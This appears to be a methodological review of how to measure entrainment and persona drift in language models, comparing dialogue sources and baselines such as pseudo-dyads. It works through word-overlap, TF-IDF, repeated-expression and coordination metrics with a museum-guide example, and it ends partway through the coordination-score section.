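# Measuring how far language models take on the wording, sentence structure and style of their conversation partners

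## Entrainment, persona drift and the quantities to be measured

People who talk to each other start to talk alike. They settle on the same names for things, reuse each other's sentence patterns and move toward a similar level of formality. This adaptation of a speaker's language toward that of their conversation partner is usually called entrainment. Some researchers call it convergence, accommodation or alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

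Large language models show a similar pattern in their replies. This often doesn't matter, but it does when a model has been instructed or trained to keep a persona, meaning a particular character, traits, facts and manner. For example, researchers test tutoring software by having models play students, and a simulated beginner who slowly turns into an expert ruins the test. Persona drift is movement away from the persona as a dialogue goes on. On some measures, a model that has only picked up its partner's way of writing appears to have drifted, so anyone who measures drift needs to know how much of the measured change is entrainment.

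### Entrainment between people

*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) traces the term to a maze game that Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson studied in 1987, in which pairs of players settled on a common scheme for describing locations. Word choice still gives some of the clearest demonstrations. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) summarises experiments by Brennan and Herbert Clark in which two people who could not see each other lined up identical sets of picture cards. When the set held only one fish, "fish" was enough to identify it. When the experimenters added more fish, people had to say something like "the rainbow fish". After they removed the extra fish, "fish" would have been enough again, but in 46–52% of cases people kept exactly the term they had been using for a card. Two separate conversations had only a 10% chance of using the same term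 for the same common object.

Speakers are more likely to use a sentence structure just after they have encountered it, an effect called structural priming. The standard example is the choice between "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" and "the cowboy offering the robber the banana". *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) describes an experiment by Branigan and colleagues in which two people took turns describing pictures, one of them secretly working from a script. The structure of the scripted description strongly influenced the structure of the real subject's next description. Psychologists call the scripted sentence the prime and the subject's sentence the target.

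Style includes formality, accent, speech rate and length of turns. During the 1973 Watergate hearings, President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, matched the formality of his language to that of four of the senators questioning him. Giles and Ogay (2007) cite the case in *Communication Accommodation Theory* and suppose that Dean wanted to sound convincing.

There are three classic explanations for why people do this. Pickering and Garrod hold that the process is largely automatic. Understanding a sentence activates its words and structures, and an active structure is more likely to appear in the listener's next sentence. This priming requires no thought about the partner's mind, and speakers resort to such reasoning only when priming fails to align them. Priming at one level also strengthens priming at another. For example, subjects in the cowboy experiment copied the structure considerably more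 often when they also used the same verb.

Giles explains convergence socially. In accommodation theory, people converge because they want approval, and people tend to like those who resemble them. They can also diverge to stress a group identity. Status matters too, and subordinates usually move toward superiors. Counting words can miss a speaker's intent, however. Giles and Ogay report that when Castilian speakers in Spain tried to speak Catalan, Catalan speakers often answered in Castilian. By any outward measure the Catalan speakers had converged, but they intended to keep the other person at a distance, following the norm of the time that Catalan was for use among Catalans.

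Brennan and Clark explain shared words by conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements with a particular partner about how to see and name a thing. Whoever says "the rainbow fish" proposes a description, and the partner accepts or amends it. If so, a change of partner should weaken the habit, and people who went on with a new partner were indeed more likely to return to plain "fish". Brennan suggests that speakers may remember which terms they share with whom, but that the new partner may also have said "yeah" as soon as they heard "fish", which showed the speaker that the rest was unnecessary.

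These explanations are compatible, and priming alone seems insufficient. Wu and Cai review studies in which people typed to a computer partner that a start-up screen presented as either basic or advanced. The two systems behaved identically and so supplied the same primes, but people reused more words from the one they believed was basic.

### The same pattern from a text predictor

A language model uses all the text so far, including the partner's messages, to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the human dialogues that the model learned from, replies resemble the turns before them, for the reasons above. A model that predicts such text well will therefore write replies that resemble the partner's turns. This doesn't require a desire for approval or an agreement with the partner.

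At a more basic level, language models become more likely to produce a word simply because it appeared in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes, and the probability of "Promotion" as the next word rose. Across their tests, such words started with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and an earlier appearance in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100. There was no conversation partner, and the word's meaning in context could not explain the rise. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. For example, after the sentence "Paris is part of France" appears in the prompt, it becomes a more probable answer to a question about Tokyo. The effect shrinks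 as models get larger.

This outwardly resembles priming, but Niu and colleagues say that their name for it, "contextual entrainment", implies no link to human entrainment. A word whose probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 will still almost never appear, so these experiments show that a word's mere presence in the prompt has an effect, but not how much of the entrainment in a real dialogue comes from that effect.

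*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) offers more direct evidence about dialogue by comparing pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and chat. Sixteen models took over one speaker's turns in existing human dialogues. The pretrained models generally adapted more than the instruction-tuned ones, although the instruction-tuned models repeated more proper nouns. One would expect the reverse if entrainment came mainly from a learned tendency to please users. Chat training may still add some accommodation, but prediction from context seems to produce plenty without it.

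So the cause cannot be identified from the outward pattern alone. In 1996, Brennan used the word "convergence" for people's adoption of a computer's terms, in case the process differed from entrainment between people. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) chose the neutral word "adaptation" for the same reason in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. When applied to a model, "entrainment" is also best read as a neutral description of the text.

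### A museum guide

Suppose a model is instructed to play a guide in a museum of ancient art who speaks in full, formal sentences. It begins, "Good afternoon. I have been a guide in this museum for twelve years, and I would be glad to show you the Greek rooms." Its partner, a visitor, writes a few short, casual messages, then asks, "ok cool, whats the big jar for". Here are two replies the model might give.

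- The casual reply: "the big jar is for wine, i show it on every tour"
- The role-breaking reply: "The vessel held wine at banquets. I should add that I do not work in this museum; I am only a visitor, like you."

The casual reply matches the visitor's style, including the capitalization, but the speaker is still a guide who gives tours. In the role-breaking reply, the speaker is no longer a guide, although the style stays formal throughout, including the punctuation.

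### Overlap, partner-specific increment and change over time

Researchers use words like "convergence" for at least three different quantities, and a result about one is often mistaken for a result about another.

Overlap is the amount of language two turns share, whatever the cause. Of the twelve different words in the casual reply, four ("the", "big", "jar", "for") also occur in the visitor's question, so by this simple count the overlap is one third. The role-breaking reply has 22 different words and shares only "the", an overlap of about 5%. Overlap is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because two people discussing a jar will both say "jar", and nearly any two stretches of English share "the".

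The partner-specific increment is the overlap with the real partner minus the overlap with an unrelated speaker. Suppose a visitor in another conversation wrote "is the shop open yet". The casual reply shares two words with that message, "is" and "the", for an overlap of one sixth, so its increment is one third minus one sixth, or one sixth. The role-breaking reply has an increment of zero, because "the" occurs in both visitors' messages. But if the unrelated visitor had asked "why is the big jar cracked", the casual reply would have shared four words with that message too, and its increment would also have been zero. The choice of unrelated speaker, which is part of setting the comparison baseline, can therefore determine the result.

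Change over time is the rise or fall of similarity between the speakers as the dialogue goes on. Either this change or the partner-specific increment can occur without the other. A guide who turns casual in the second reply and stays that way has a large increment but, from then on, no change. If two copies of one model are instructed to write in different styles and both gradually slip back into the model's default style, they grow more similar turn by turn, though neither has adapted to the other. Each would have become just as similar to a copy in some other conversation.

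Kandra and colleagues measured both quantities in conversations that GPT-4o held with itself under assigned styles. They found a partner-specific increment: sentence structures in the later part of a conversation had occurred more often in the other speaker's earlier part than in an unrelated conversation. They then cut conversations into sections of 200 words and found that the two speakers' sentence structures grew steadily more alike. This second finding alone would fit equally well with the speakers slipping back from their assigned styles. The comparison with unrelated conversations makes adaptation to the partner the better explanation, and a study that reports only rising similarity lacks that support.

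### When a change of manner counts as persona drift

These quantities don't measure whether the model is still keeping to its persona as the guide. Researchers measure that with a persona-consistency score, which is any number meant to measure how well a model's output fits its persona. The score often comes from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. Different scores measure different kinds of consistency. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, has separate scores for agreement with the persona's description, agreement with the model's own earlier lines, and answers to questions about the persona.

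Researchers also disagree about what drift is. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) defines it as a progressive divergence of the model's behaviour from its assigned role. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026), a study of coding assistants, defines it as a change in the "observable response register", or manner of speaking, relative to matched reference contexts. This second definition does not assume that anything deeper in the model has changed, so a change in manner is enough to count as drift.

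In the museum example, a score based on register will be lower for the casual reply but may well stay high for the role-breaking one. A score based on questions such as "what is your job here?" will do the reverse. An LLM judge asked for one overall number could mark down either reply, and the number alone does not show which kind of change lowered it. A model may therefore score as if it had lost its persona when it has only taken on its partner's manner, or keep a good score when its persona has changed but its manner has not.

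The low score for the casual reply is partly justified, though, because the instruction asked for full, formal sentences. If it had said only "you are a museum guide", the same reply would have followed it. Whether entrainment counts as drift depends on whether manner of speaking is part of the persona, which many persona descriptions don't specify. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) treats voice and role as separate requirements, each of which can fail without the other, and permits a change of register when the context calls for it or the user asks for it. Someone applying that standard would still have to decide whether a visitor who types "ok cool" has called for a casual reply.

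Entrainment and genuine drift may also share a cause. Leins and colleagues cite a hypothesis from earlier work that, as a conversation grows, the original instruction influences the model less and less relative to the accumulated dialogue, much of which the partner wrote. If the hypothesis holds, the guide's formality and identity could fade together, and a correlation between an entrainment metric and a persona-consistency score would not show that the score merely reflects style.

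## Choosing the dialogues and the comparison baseline

In the museum example, changing only the unrelated visitor changed the partner-specific increment. The choice of dialogues and of what to compare them with therefore shapes a result before anyone picks a metric. Shared topic is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out.

### Where the dialogues come from

One option is to have a model replace one of the speakers in a recorded human conversation. Blevins and colleagues did this by showing each model at least five human turns and having it write the next one. They then added the other speaker's next turn from the recording, had the model reply again, and so on, keeping the model's earlier replies in its context. Every model therefore responds to the same partner's words on the same topic, and each reply can be compared with what the real person said at that point.

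The drawback is that the partner cannot react to the model's replies. If a hotel guest originally asked for breakfast at 7:30 and the model generates a request for 9:00 instead, the clerk's next line will still confirm 7:30. The model's input also includes earlier turns by the person it replaces, so it may continue that person's style rather than adapt to the partner's. Blevins and colleagues capped replies at 40 tokens, so reply length isn't natural. Their material came from English learners' dialogues, radio interviews and film scripts, which don't much resemble someone asking a chatbot for help.

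When two models talk to each other, as in the GPT-4o conversations of Kandra and colleagues, each can react to the other. The researcher can give each a persona and run as many conversations as the budget allows. But how closely they stay on topic depends on the prompt, and every earlier turn in the context comes from a model. Two copies of one model also write alike from the start, because they had the same training.

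Such dialogues can differ greatly from human ones in the number and length of their turns. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had three models play PhotoBook with copies of themselves. In this game, two players work out which photographs they have in common. GPT-4.1 pairs used about 800 words per game in 15 turns, while people used about 338 words in 74 turns. A metric that compares neighbouring turns would therefore compare turns of about 55 words for GPT-4.1 and about 5 words for people.

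Logs of real users capture ordinary use, on topics that users chose themselves. WildChat, described in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), contains 1,039,785 conversations between people and a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had no accounts and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so any adaptation to a user must have happened within a single conversation.

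In logged chats, the researcher can't control what users ask for. Someone who pastes in an essay for correction wants most of the words back, so overlap is high even without entrainment. Logged chats can also be long. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) sampled 5,000 English WildChat conversations, which averaged about 2,560 tokens each. The learners' dialogues, one of its human comparisons, averaged about 130. The longer a reply is, the more likely it is to contain any given word by chance.

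In conversation logs, the user and the model may both be adapting to each other. A user's message can resemble the model's previous reply because the user has adapted, or because the model had already adapted to the user. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) therefore measures both directions in the same conversations, comparing each user message with the model's preceding reply and each reply with the user's preceding message. This shows which side's similarity is larger, although a model's early adaptation can still raise the user's figure. Conversations between more similar speakers may also last longer, and the late turns would then come from an unrepresentative group of conversations.

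Reference games give the researcher the most control. One player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out of a set, so each guess is either right or wrong. In a repeated game the same pictures come back several times, which keeps the topic constant and lets the researcher compare later descriptions of a picture with the first. People usually shorten their descriptions as they settle on a name. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, found that five models of the time did not do this unprompted. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds, and they followed the human pattern only when the prompt told them both to shorten their messages and to reuse the same words.

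Researchers can hold the partner constant here too. When Hua and Artzi tested models as matchers, they used recorded human descriptions for the director's part, so the director could not adapt to the model. But describing pictures reveals a lot about shared words and rather little about tone or formality, which matter more for most personas.

### What each baseline rules out

The simplest baseline is a random utterance from elsewhere in the same dataset. It accounts for the overlap between any two similar texts, which can be large. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, interleaved people's real turns with random turns from other everyday conversations and scored each pair from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (a verbatim repeat). In one example, a speaker says that Laura never gets off the phone. The real answer, which calls Laura "amazing once on the phone", scored 0.13 for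 words and 0.21 for sentence structure. The random line "no but at home what do they speak" scored 0 for words but 0.38 for structure.

A random utterance usually comes from a conversation about something else, so greater similarity to the real partner's turn could be due to shared topic rather than adaptation. Chen and colleagues compare each turn with the real partner's previous turn and with a random partner turn from another conversation, and they say that this deals with topic. It does so only partly, because they draw the other conversation from the whole collection without matching its subject. They count function words rather than nouns, which reduces the effect of topic, but a request for a love letter and a request for code will probably differ in pronouns too.

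Random draws also add noise. Chen and colleagues ran the same test of change over time in two implementations with different draws and got p-values of 0.056 and 0.003. They then repeated the analysis with ten sets of draws. Averaging over many random partners for every turn would reduce this noise further.

Priming experiments can use an unrelated sentence as the baseline, which replaces the earlier text (the prime) rather than the speaker. The researcher measures how probable a target sentence is after a prime with the same structure, and again after the unrelated sentence. This comparison controls for how common the target's form is in general, since "gave the boy the book" may be the more common form. If the unrelated sentence is also about a different topic, the difference in probability could come from topic or repeated words instead of structure.

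A better control rewrites the partner's messages in a different style but keeps their content. The museum visitor's "ok cool, whats the big jar for" could become "Thank you. What is the big jar for?" Over many replies, a difference in the guide's style would then come from the visitor's style rather than the topic. This control would still not show that the text has to come from a conversation partner, because the same text might have the same effect if no partner had written it.

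In turn replacement, the baseline is what the real person said at the same position. It shows whether the model takes on more of the partner's language than the person did, so a dialogue that invites repetition can't by itself explain a score higher than the person's. It doesn't estimate overlap without adaptation, because the person may have been adapting too. Topic may still contribute to the difference, for example if the model answers questions by restating them and the person didn't.

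The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model after its first turn. The partner's later turns respond to the person's actual words and may reuse some of them, which would raise the overlap between those turns and the person's next reply.

The pseudo-dyad is the baseline that controls for topic most directly. It pairs one speaker's turns with those of someone from another dialogue who was doing the same task, ideally at the same stage. The two speakers discuss the same things but never talked to each other. If the language of real partners still overlaps more, shared topic and task vocabulary can't easily explain the difference. The remaining explanations all involve shared history, such as priming, an agreement on what to call something, or a detail that only one pair happened to discuss. Pseudo-dyads need closely matching dialogues, so they suit reference games but are hard to build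 from user logs, where two people rarely ask for quite the same thing.

### GPT-5 pairs and human pairs in a tangram game

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudo-dyads to test whether pairs of GPT-5 models form the conceptual pacts that Brennan and Clark described in people. The study used a game with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard name. The human data came from 42 pairs who played the game aloud for a total of 3,288 rounds. In each round, the director saw a board of 20 shapes with one marked, and the matcher had to find the marked shape. Correct guesses earned a point, wrong ones lost two, and the players swapped roles after each correct guess.

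Forty-five GPT-5 pairs played 905 rounds of a typed version of the game. Their instructions were close to those given to the human players, and they could see the whole history of messages and images. Because the models could not click, each shape had a two-letter label, and a session ended as soon as a director revealed a label.

To build the pseudo-dyads, Wang and colleagues extended earlier methods, including *ALIGN*, a software library by Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli. For each round from one pair, their program looked for a round from another pair with a matching target, no more than two positions earlier or later in the session. The target had to be the identical piece for GPT-5 and a piece with the same outline for people. The program also looked for a similar number of turns and the same outcome, but relaxed these conditions when it found no match. It matched the longest dialogues first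 and used each dialogue in no more than one pseudo-dyad. This produced 20 GPT-5 pseudo-dyads with 238 rounds and 21 human ones with 204. Positions matched exactly in 82% of the GPT-5 rounds and 42% of the human rounds.

To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues started with expressions that both speakers in a pair used. They dropped function words and very frequent words, then grouped variants such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape". Finally, they counted the share of turns that contained at least one of the remaining expressions.

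Among people, about one turn in five did. In the human pseudo-dyads hardly any did, and 13 of the 21 had no shared expression at all. The odds of a turn containing one (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 6.85 times as high with the real partner. For GPT-5 the mean share was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-dyads. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with no difference. (The ratio comes from a regression rather than from the two means, so it can lean the other way.)

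Without the pseudo-dyads, an overlap of 98% would have looked like very strong entrainment. Much of that overlap comes from the length of GPT-5's turns, because two long descriptions are almost certain to share some wording. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens and human turns about 7. Where people said "the batman", GPT-5 wrote descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

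GPT-5 also barely shortened its descriptions. Between the first and second mention of a shape, the human director's descriptions fell from 29 words to 15 on average, or 47.3%, while GPT-5's fell from 72 to 69, or 3.6%. People needed 3.93 turns per correct guess over their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while GPT-5 needed 2.03 throughout. The models were right in 95% of rounds, and people in 99.8%. The models failed more often later on, when they had the most history to draw on.

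The high overlap also weakens the negative finding. At 98%, overlap has almost no room to rise further between real partners, so the measure could miss a real partner-specific effect. Wang and colleagues also counted how much shared material each round contained, not just whether a turn had any. On that measure, the real GPT-5 pairs scored modestly higher than the pseudo-dyads in the middle rounds. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that there is little partner-specific overlap better than the conclusion that there is none.

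The human odds ratio may be too high because real human dialogues averaged 78 rounds and human pseudo-dyads about 10. A longer dialogue gives two speakers more chances to use the same expression. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because Brennan found that separate conversations rarely used the same term.

Wang and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. All 45 pairs saw images from a single human session, though they started at different points in the sequence. Label leaks cut every session short, so each shape came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. The shorter sessions can't explain the difference in shortening, which already appeared at the second mention, but longer sessions might have revealed some later adaptation.

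The game didn't penalise long messages either. Wang and colleagues accept that this probably explains why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long. They argue that it doesn't explain the missing increment, because even wordy partners should overlap more with each other than with strangers if their shared history matters. This argument would be more convincing if wordiness hadn't already pushed the overlap measure to its maximum.

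There is good evidence that the effort of producing an utterance affects its length. *From partners to populations* (2021) presents a mathematical model of how people settle on names, in which speakers weigh how informative an utterance is against the effort of producing it. Once a short name has become as informative as the long description, speakers in the model favour the short name because it takes less effort.

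Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model on the same trade-off. They sampled several descriptions of an image, had a simulated matcher guess from each, and trained the model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. In games about photographs with human matchers, the model's messages became 41% shorter over the game and success rose by 16%. Training on success alone made messages 7% longer. A model's failure to shorten therefore seems to reflect what its training rewarded more than any inability. But the study had no pseudo-dyads, so the model may have reached the same short names with any partner.

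### Conventions between people and models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of GPT-5. Their players described the same ten tangrams five times, swapping roles, and learned after every guess which shape was the target. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% correct while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56. By the end, successive descriptions of the same shape overlapped about twice as much in GPT-5 pairs as in human pairs.

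Jones and colleagues argue that the low starting accuracy shows that the models built real conventions during the game. If similar descriptions were enough, two copies of GPT-5 should have been accurate from the start. This is a good argument that history helped, but it doesn't show that the partner mattered. A matcher can find an earlier description in its context, along with the right answer, and pick the same shape again. A copy that had played with a different partner might have nearly the same descriptions in its context and do just as well.

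Swapping matchers between games halfway through would settle this. Among people, an expression agreed with one partner can slow or confuse another, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026). The same paper proposes that machines keep explicit records of which names a pair has settled on, is still negotiating or has ruled out. Researchers could then inspect a pact directly instead of inferring it from overlap.

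Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 model did much worse than either kind of matched pair. They started at 54% correct and reached only about 70%, with 30-word messages. One reason may be that people mostly described the shapes by analogy, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs were then about as short as those between people, but accuracy and overlap were still lower. Imitating how people describe the shapes was therefore not enough, and Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to interpret the shapes in similar ways.

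Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They formed 89 pairs, covering all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher. Each pair matched 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds of free typed chat. Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% and used fewer words each round. Accuracy in GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%, and their word use did not decrease. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points per round, partly because the model kept adding new wording and sometimes described baskets in the wrong order.

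At least 60% of the content words in the GPT-5.2 pairs' descriptions came from the previous round's description of the same basket. Zeng and colleagues don't count this as a pact, because the descriptions were long and hardly changed. They interpret overlap alongside length and accuracy, which is sensible when there are no pseudo-dyads as a baseline.

The two studies may disagree about model pairs because of their settings. Jones and colleagues let GPT-5 reason briefly before answering, whereas Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main experiment. When Zeng and colleagues switched it on, accuracy in GPT-5.2 pairs never fell below 83%, but they ran each setting at most twice. The games also differed in feedback and roles. Both studies nonetheless found that model pairs hardly shortened their messages without being told to. In both, overlap was still higher between models than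 between people, so high overlap between two models is weak evidence of a pact.

### Matching the question to the design

No single combination of dialogue and baseline answers every question about entrainment. The last column of the table lists the main rival explanation that each design does not rule out.

| Research question | Source of dialogue | Baseline | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
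| Does the model take on more of the partner's language than a person would? | Human dialogue with one speaker's turns replaced | The human reply at the same position, plus random utterances | Habits such as restating the question |
| Does the partner's wording or style change the reply? | Scripted partner turns | The same content in another form; for sentence structure, also an unrelated prime | Whether the partner matters, or only the text |
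| Does the model adapt to this partner beyond the shared topic and task? | Repeated reference game or another fixed task | Pseudo-dyads with the same target and stage | Which part of the shared history is responsible |
| Has a pair formed a conceptual pact? | Repeated reference game | Pseudo-dyads, read with length and accuracy; ideally a change of partner | A measure near its ceiling |
| Do two models adapt to each other or slip back to a default style? | Two models in conversation | Pairs from other conversations with the same personas, topic and stage | Near-identical output from copies of one model |
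| Do models and users adapt to each other in ordinary use? | User logs, measured in both directions | Many random partner turns, matched on topic where possible | Remaining topic differences and which conversations last |

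## Measuring shared word choice

After choosing dialogues and a baseline, a researcher must decide what counts as shared language. Words are the easiest to start with, because software can find them without parsing sentences or judging tone. But the usual formulas give different scores for even a single pair of turns, and long replies and shared topics affect each formula differently.

### Word overlap

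So far, overlap has meant the share of distinct words in the reply that also occur in the partner's turn, ignoring capitals and punctuation. When the museum visitor asked, "ok cool, whats the big jar for", the guide's casual reply was "the big jar is for wine, i show it on every tour". Four of the reply's 12 distinct words occur in the question, so the overlap was 4/12, or 0.33.

Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, call this formula "vocabulary overlap". Kumar and Dušek (2023), in *LEEETs-Dial*, call it precision and report it alongside recall, the share of the partner's words that the reply reuses. The reply reuses four of the visitor's seven words, so recall is 4/7, or 0.57. Dubuisson Duplessis, Langlet and colleagues (2021), in *Towards alignment strategies in human-agent interactions based on measures of lexical repetitions*, use the name "vocabulary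 overlap" for a different formula, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two turns combined, giving 4/15, or 0.27. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

A longer reply usually lowers precision and raises recall. If the guide adds, "the painting on it is cool, a lion hunting two deer near some trees", the reply has 22 different words and shares a fifth one, "cool", with the question. Precision drops to 0.23 and recall rises to 0.71, though the guide's way of writing has hardly changed. Kumar and Dušek saw this pattern in GPT-4, whose long replies covered many of the user's words but had lower precision. Some researchers also divide precision by the length of the partner's turn. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016) point out in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*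 that this gives replies to short messages a higher maximum score than replies to long ones. It is safer to report precision and recall together and to compare replies of similar length.

Researchers often delete stop words (very common, mostly grammatical words) before they count. Without "the", "is", "for", "i", "it" and "on", the casual reply keeps six words and shares two of them, so its overlap happens to stay at 0.33. A stop list that also contained "every" would make it 2/5, or 0.40. The unrelated message "is the shop open yet" shared only "is" and "the" with the reply, so the baseline falls to zero and the partner-specific increment rises from 0.17 to 0.33. With "why is the big jar cracked" as the baseline, the increment is still zero. Deleting stop words removes the overlap that nearly any two English sentences have, but not the overlap that comes from topic. It also removes the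 function words that studies of style rely on.

Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form, so "jars" counts as "jar". If the guide had answered "big jars are for wine", the overlap would be 2/5 without lemmatisation and 3/5 with it. Spelling also affects the overlap. If the software expands "whats" to "what is", the casual reply has a fifth shared word and its overlap rises to 0.42.

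None of these steps links "vessel" to "jar", which is often an advantage because lexical entrainment largely consists of choosing one name for a thing over another. Kumar and Dušek give the example of a hotel guest who asks for a "reservation" and a system that replies about a "booking". For a persona with its own vocabulary, a short list of such pairs can be more informative than total overlap. If the guide is supposed to say "vessel", the researcher can count how often the model switches to "jar" after the visitor uses it.

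A reply can share many words with the user's message and still be poor. Kumar and Dušek trained a booking system, built on the small model GPT-2, to favour the user's words. Their strongest setting raised recall of those words from about 24% to 46%, but the share of users' requests the system fulfilled fell from about 65% to 46%. Some replies scored well on overlap simply by repeating the user's phrases.

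### TF-IDF cosine

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is its count in the turn multiplied by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of turns in the collection and n is the number of turns that contain the word. The cosine similarity of two turns is found by multiplying the two weights of each word they share, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both turns. A turn's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 0 when the turns share no words with nonzero weight and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions.

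Suppose that, in a collection of museum conversations, each of the six stop words occurs in half of all turns, "jar" and "wine" each occur in one turn in 100, and each of the other words in the question and reply occurs in one turn in ten. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are about 0.3 for the stop words, 2 for "jar" and "wine", and 1 for the rest. Multiplying each shared word's weight in the question by its weight in the reply gives 0.09 each for "the" and "for", 1 for "big" and 4 for "jar", which add up to 5.18. The question's length is 2.86 and the reply's is 3.54, so the cosine is 5.18 / (2.86 × 3.54), or 0.51. The role-breaking reply, which began "The vessel held wine at banquets", shares only "the" with the question. If "vessel" and "banquets" are as rare as "jar", its cosine is below 0.01.

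Stop words now hardly matter, and deleting them leaves the casual reply at 0.51. Topic matters a lot, because "jar" alone contributes 4 of the 5.18. If "cracked" is as rare as "jar" and "why" is as common as "big", the unrelated message "why is the big jar cracked" scores 0.46 against the same reply, which leaves an increment of only 0.05. TF-IDF cosine is therefore good at finding replies on the same topic, but it separates entrainment from topic poorly unless the baseline shares the topic, as pseudo-dyads do.

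Adding words to the reply that the partner didn't use lowers the cosine, and rare words lower it most. Lemmatisation creates new matches and changes the weights, since "jar" becomes more common once "jars" is counted with it. The weights also depend on the collection of texts, so a researcher should calculate them once, from a fixed set, and use them for every model and baseline.

### Repeated expressions

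Neither of these measures accounts for word order. The reply "for wine. the jar is big" has an overlap of 0.67 with the visitor's question but repeats none of its phrases. Dubuisson Duplessis and colleagues count repeated expressions instead. Their free program, *dialign*, finds every unbroken sequence of words that both speakers have used, including single words, and drops any sequence that appears only inside a longer shared one. From the question and the casual reply, it would keep "the big jar" and "for" but not "big jar".

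One of the program's scores is the share of a speaker's words that repeat shared expressions, here 4/12, or 0.33. Molnar and colleagues used the same program but counted only expressions of two words or more, which leaves "the big jar". They divided the number of expressions, rather than the number of words in them, by the number of words in the reply, which gives 1/12, or 0.08. This score can exceed 1 because expressions can overlap, and it reached 2.8 in one of their collections.

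*Dialign* can also score a single reply while the dialogue is in progress. This version counts only expressions that both speakers have already used. Read literally, the definition gives the casual reply a score of 0, because the guide is using "the big jar" for the first time. A later reply that repeated it would score higher. The program also reports who introduced each expression and how much each speaker repeats their own phrases. Self-repetition is worth checking in a language model because, if the partner picks up one of the model's phrases and the model keeps using it, the model's score for shared expressions rises even though it has adopted nothing from the partner.

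Deleting stop words before matching can create matches that aren't in the original text. Without "is", for instance, the casual reply would contain the visitor's whole phrase "the big jar for". It is better to match first and then discard expressions made up only of stop words. Lemmatisation lets "big jars" match "big jar". A longer reply can contain more shared expressions but also more new words, so extra length can raise or lower the score.

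Some evidence suggests that counting shared expressions detects a response to the partner better than counting shared single words. Molnar and colleagues studied recorded telephone conversations and a task in which one person guides another along a route on a map. In both, a turn shared on average 13% of its words with any one of the nine turns before it. This figure did not fall as the turns got further apart, and speakers reused their own words more than their partner's. Shared expressions, however, became rarer with distance, and speakers repeated their partner's expressions more than their own. GPT-2 and two other older models learned some of this pattern when trained on the same kind of dialogue.

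How often shared expressions appear depends on the task and on which expressions the program keeps. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue*, a 2024 study of people describing unfamiliar objects to each other, found shared expressions in 34% of utterances. Wang and colleagues, who filtered out very frequent words, found them in about one in five turns of a tangram game.

### The coordination score

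Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, use a score that requires many exchanges. It applies to any feature that a turn either has or lacks, such as a negation:

coordination = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's turn had it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose the partner negates in 40 of 100 turns, and the model negates in 24 of its replies to those 40 turns and in 12 of its replies to the other 60. The probability that the model negates after the partner does is 24/40, or 0.60. The probability that it negates in any reply is 36/100, or 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.24. A score of zero would mean that the partner's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the model negated less often after them.

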